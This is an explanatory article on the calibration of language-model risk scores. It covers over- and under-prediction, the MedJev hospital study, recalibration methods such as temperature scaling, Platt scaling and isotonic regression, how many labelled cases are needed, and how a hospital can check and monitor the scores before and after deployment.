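Ren and colleagues often found reliability curves that lay wholly above the diagonal (under-prediction) or wholly below it (over-prediction), whereas an overconfident model's curve crosses it. In their plots, a curve counts as one-sided if it is 0.2 from the diagonal on average and never more than 0.1 on the other side.

These results suggest that the models identify which features are associated with an outcome but misestimate how common it is. A patient's age and blood sugar help a model rank her risk of diabetes against other patients' risks, but they don't show whether one in ten or one in two people in the table has the disease. Ren and colleagues used a single prompt format, so it is unknown whether stating the event rate in the prompt would have helped.

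Their claim that this contradicts earlier findings of overconfidence is too strong, because Cruz and colleagues had already found both errors on the census tasks, with some tuned models scoring nearly everyone too high. The new evidence does show that overconfidence doesn't fully describe what goes wrong. Because scores were too high on some tasks and too low on others, an analyst also can't decide in advance to lower them all.

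### What unlabelled cases can show

Ren and colleagues also looked for ways to tell whether a model would perform well without using outcome data. The simplest was to describe the task and ask the model how well it would do. For the three weaker models, the answers had little relationship to the actual AUC, and even for GPT-4o they were less informative than the risk scores.

The standard deviation of a model's risk scores was the best single predictor of its AUC on a task. Across the 31 original tasks, it explained 61% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUC and 27% of the variation in Llama's. GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.72 over all 316 tasks and 0.84 on those where the standard deviation was at least 0.4. When a model gives everyone nearly the same score, it has usually detected little that distinguishes them. The model's performance on the table's other columns, for which an analyst may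 already have data, was a poor predictor of its AUC on a new task.

These checks predict how well a model's scores rank cases. A wide spread of scores is not evidence of good calibration, because it can occur alongside overconfidence, as it did in the tuned models on the census tasks.

An analyst without individual outcomes can still use a known event rate to assess calibration, because the ECE is at least as large as the difference between the mean score and the event rate. If a bank knows that 4% of its borrowers default and a model gives them an average risk of 25%, the ECE must be at least 0.21. A small difference does not establish good calibration, because scores that are too extreme can still have the right average.

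### From medical exams to patients

A medical model tested in October 2026 shows how much exam results can differ from results on patients. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested their own model, so the results are not independent. MedJev is a "System One" model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text. They made it by adapting an open model with 9 billion parameters, using hospital notes.

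On three sets of medical exam questions and diagnostic vignettes, MedJev was right 73% to 80% of the time and had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.06, close to what noise alone would produce. They then gave it hospital records and asked for the probability of several outcomes:

| Outcome | Event rate | AUC | ECE | ECE after local correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.926 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
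| Stay longer than seven days | 22.9% | 0.688 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.671 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 37.9% | 0.745 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 44.9% | 0.742 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

For death in hospital, the mean predicted risk was 0.312, twelve times the observed rate of 0.026. The difference, 0.286, equals the ECE before rounding, so the scores must have been too high in practically every bin. Yet MedJev ranked patients about as well as an XGBoost model trained on local records (AUC 0.902). That comparison may favour MedJev, because the notes used to adapt it come from the same hospital as the test patients.

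The exam questions couldn't have revealed this error. A patient's risk of death depends on how often similar patients die, and an exam score doesn't measure whether the model estimates that frequency accurately.

Other language models have had large calibration errors on the same outcome. Qwen3.5-9B, from which MedJev is derived, had an ECE of 0.43 on these patients. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to reason about 3,228 patients in an older hospital database. They sampled ten replies per patient and used the share that predicted death as the risk. The ECE was 0.24 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.58 for Qwen3-14B.

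### A model sold as calibrated

Jev, the commercial model whose interface MedJev copies, comes from TypeSafe AI, which describes the model's probabilities as calibrated. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested this claim on six datasets of yes-or-no decisions. Jev's ECE was 0.03 on WildGuardMix, where the task is to spot harmful prompts, and 0.29 on SciDocs, where the task is to judge whether a scientific document is relevant. Its AUC was above 0.9 on both. On Aegis, where the task is similar to WildGuardMix's, the ECE was much worse, at 0.18.

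Other tests have been more favourable. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier version on 37 datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* and described its probabilities for multiple-choice questions as well calibrated. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.045 for a later version on tasks with images. These results can all be right, because an average over many datasets can be low even if the ECE is high on a few. The favourable figures also concern confidence in a chosen option, where scores that are too high for some cases can cancel out scores that are too low for others. Someone filtering scientific documents should still expect a result closer to the 0.29 than to the 0.045.

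### How recalibration works

Recalibration replaces each score with a corrected one, using a function fitted to cases whose outcomes are known. The language model itself stays the same. Most methods work with the log-odds of a score p, which are

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have log-odds of about 2.2 and −2.2.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, T. As with a model's temperature setting, a T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5 and a T below 1 moves them away from it. The analyst chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled cases. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), earlier studies cut the ECE by up to a factor of ten this way on some tasks.

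Platt scaling fits two numbers:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The slope b spreads the scores out or pulls them together, and the intercept a moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling for a yes-or-no outcome is Platt scaling with a = 0 and b = 1/T. An analyst can also set b to 1 and fit only the intercept.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. Suppose four groups of equal size, ordered by score, have observed frequencies of 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.60. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives the four groups values of 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.60. It can fit any rising curve, but it follows chance variation in the data more closely than the other methods.

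None of these methods can repair a bad ranking. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) points out that temperature and Platt scaling keep the order of the confidence scores, so they rely on higher confidence already meaning higher accuracy. GPT-4o mini had an AUC of 0.43 on a table of telescope signals, so the best rising recalibration curve would be nearly flat. Every signal would get a score close to the event rate, and the ECE would look excellent despite the bad ranking.

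*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also says that temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of questions by confidence, but it used questions with four options, where it can. Suppose a model gives two options 0.50 each on one question, and on another gives one option 0.49 and the other three 0.17 each. Its confidence is slightly higher on the first question. A temperature of 0.5 reverses the order, because confidence stays at 0.50 on the first question and rises to 0.73 on the second.

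Testing a correction requires different cases from those used to fit it. Isotonic regression sets each new score to the observed frequency of its group, so the ECE on the fitting cases is zero by construction. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used 1,000 questions to fit the temperature and another 1,000 for the main experiments. In medical data, all of a patient's records should go on the same side of the split, as in the MedJev study.

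### Matching the correction to the error

The direction of the error determines which method can work. This table applies three corrections to the same scores:

| Original score | Temperature of 2 | Intercept of −2.8 | Intercept of −2.8 and slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Temperature scaling always leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged, so it suits an overconfident model whose errors are symmetrical around 0.50. The overconfident model in the first section gave scores of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 to groups with event rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. A temperature of 2.1 would make all three scores match those rates.

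Temperature scaling can't correct over-prediction. MedJev's average risk of 0.312 has log-odds of −0.79, and the observed rate of 2.6% has log-odds of −3.62. A temperature of 0.22 would lower 0.312 to 0.026, but it would also raise 0.86 to 0.9998. The model gave 0.86 to an invented 81-year-old woman in intensive care, and her corrected risk should presumably be lower than 0.86.

An intercept of about −2.8, the difference between the two log-odds, moves every score in the right direction. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.06, and the 81-year-old's 0.86 becomes 0.27. This is only a first estimate, because when scores vary, the average corrected score will still be somewhat above 2.6%. The analyst should therefore fit the intercept to the cases rather than calculate it from the two averages. Lee and colleagues fitted an intercept and a slope; the slope adjusts for scores that are too extreme or too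 similar.

A reliability diagram of the uncorrected scores, drawn before recalibrating, helps show which correction to use. If the curve lies wholly on one side of the diagonal, the correction needs an intercept. If it crosses the diagonal near 0.5, temperature scaling may be enough. If both errors occur, Platt scaling is the natural choice. If a model's scores are too high for one group of people and too low for another, no single recalibration curve will correct both groups.

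### How many labelled cases

Lee and colleagues state in their abstract that 50 to 200 labelled examples reduced the ECE for death in hospital to 0.007. But the ECEs were higher in their experiment with different sample sizes. With 50 examples the ECE was about 0.03, and with 200 it ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the yes-or-no outcomes.

An ECE of 0.03 is poor when only 2.6% of patients die, since predicting zero risk for every patient would give an ECE of 0.026. Even an ECE of 0.007 is about a quarter of the death rate. A random sample of 50 patients contains about one death on average, and more than a quarter of such samples contain none.

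Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, recommends at least 500 local patients. The recommendation is based on a preregistered simulation, in which every patient's true risk is known, and on four real clinical datasets. The study tested logistic regression and pretrained models for tables but not language models, so the figure is only a guide for them.

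In the simulation, corrections fitted to 100 patients made models developed on 500 patients worse. In one setting with a 10% event rate, Platt scaling raised the average error of the model TabPFN-3.5 from 0.015 to 0.035. When the corrections were fitted to 500 patients, fitting an intercept alone or with a slope did not harm these models and sometimes helped slightly. Isotonic regression was the worst method with either 100 or 500 patients.

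Recalibration helped much more when the event rate differed between populations. In data from a stroke trial, 80% of the patients used to develop the models died or became dependent, compared with 55% of those used to test them. Platt scaling on 500 local patients cut the average error from at least 0.20 to between 0.014 and 0.023. Using a language model without local training is probably closer to this case than to using a model developed on the hospital's own patients.

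These results are compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that small samples help. With 100 patients and an event rate of 10%, the observed rate has a standard error of three percentage points. Correcting a model to match that observed rate is likely to harm a model that is off by one or two points and to help one that is off by 29. For the same reason, Ebrahim advises against recalibrating a model developed on a large sample from the same population.

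Even 500 patients may be too few for a rare outcome, since at a death rate of 2.6% they include only about 13 deaths. A hospital that knows its death rate from several years of records can set the intercept so that the average score on recent patients matches that rate, and keep the labelled cases for testing the result.

### When only a cutoff is needed

Some users don't need the probability itself. For example, a company that screens prompts needs only a cutoff that lets few harmful ones through, and it can choose this cutoff from labelled cases without recalibrating.

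Messoudi and Mansar used a method called Learn Then Test for this. Suppose the company allows up to 5% of the prompts it lets through to be harmful. The method tests possible cutoffs in a fixed order. For each one, it counts the labelled prompts below the cutoff and the harmful ones among them, then calculates the chance of seeing that few harmful prompts if the true rate were 5%. It accepts the cutoff if this chance is at most 10%, and stops at the first failure. If one of 100 prompts is harmful, the chance is 4% and the cutoff passes. If two are harmful, the chance is 12% and the cutoff fails, although the observed rate of 2% is well below the limit.

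Across the six datasets, Learn Then Test exceeded the risk limit in 7.8% of settings, while simpler ways of choosing a cutoff, such as using the risk limit itself, exceeded it in roughly half.

### Corrections fitted elsewhere

Fitted corrections have mostly failed to transfer between datasets. Lee and colleagues fitted a temperature on questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and applied it to three other sets. ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.038 on another version of the exam questions, fell from 0.063 to 0.061 on diagnostic vignettes, and rose from 0.071 to 0.112 on published case reports. The first two changes are small enough to be noise.

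Image models have had the same problem. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), temperatures fitted on chest X-rays from one dataset gave no consistent improvement on another. The models were underconfident on the first dataset, so the fitted temperatures made their scores more extreme. On the second dataset, this made the models more confident in their mistakes.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to its dataset. Researchers usually fit a new temperature for every model and dataset, and *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) defends this practice as a light way to adapt a model to a new field. The main counterexample comes from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that a single temperature largely corrected the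 miscalibration of one tuned model on three sets of questions.

An intercept is even less likely to transfer than a temperature, because it depends on the event rate. If the only difference between two hospitals is how common the event is, the correction has a simple form:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the new rate − log-odds of the old rate

When a model moves from a hospital with a 2.6% death rate to one with 5%, this adjustment adds 0.68 to the log-odds, so a calibrated score of 0.10 becomes 0.18. But if the second hospital has more deaths because its patients are older, and the model already takes age into account, the adjustment counts age twice. Only outcomes from the second hospital can show whether this is happening.

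A correction also depends on how the analyst obtains the score. Jang and colleagues compared models' token probabilities when they answered directly and when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, the models' confidence ranged widely between 0.5 and 1. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned first, its lowest confidence for any patient was 0.9998. A temperature of 2 might suit the scores obtained without reasoning, but it would only lower 0.9998 to 0.986, which is still near certainty.

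### Before using the scores

Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to flag patients at risk of dying, and about 2.6% of its patients die. It should start by running the model on its own past admissions, using the exact prompt, model version and scoring method it plans to use, and only the information staff had at the time of the prediction. A sample of 2,000 admissions would include about 52 deaths. The hospital can use 1,000 of these admissions to fit the recalibration and the other 1,000 to test it.

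The hospital first calculates the AUC, the Brier score and the mean score minus the death rate for the uncorrected scores, each with an interval. If the AUC is poor, the hospital can stop there, since recalibration won't help. If the AUC is good but the scores are too high, the hospital recalibrates by fitting an intercept, and perhaps a slope, to the first 1,000 patients.

It then repeats the measurements on the other 1,000. These include 26 deaths, so the plausible range for the death rate is about 1.8% to 3.8%. The retest can therefore detect a large remaining error, but it can't confirm that the remaining error is small. Statistical tests also give limited reassurance. In Ebrahim's simulation, only about half of the models were adequately calibrated when a first test had detected miscalibration and a second test, after the correction, found none.

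Once the model is in use, the hospital can compare expected and actual deaths. With 1,000 admissions a month and an average score of 0.026, it should expect 26 deaths, give or take about five. A single month with 40 deaths would justify an investigation, as would several months in a row with 32.

Any change to the prompt or the model calls for a new test, and probably a new correction. In *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025), adding one instruction to a clinical prompt lowered smaller models' risk estimates and raised larger models' estimates, so the effect of an edit is hard to predict. Providers can also change a hosted model without the hospital noticing. Rerunning a few hundred stored prompts every week and comparing the new scores with the old ones would reveal such a change before any outcomes are available.
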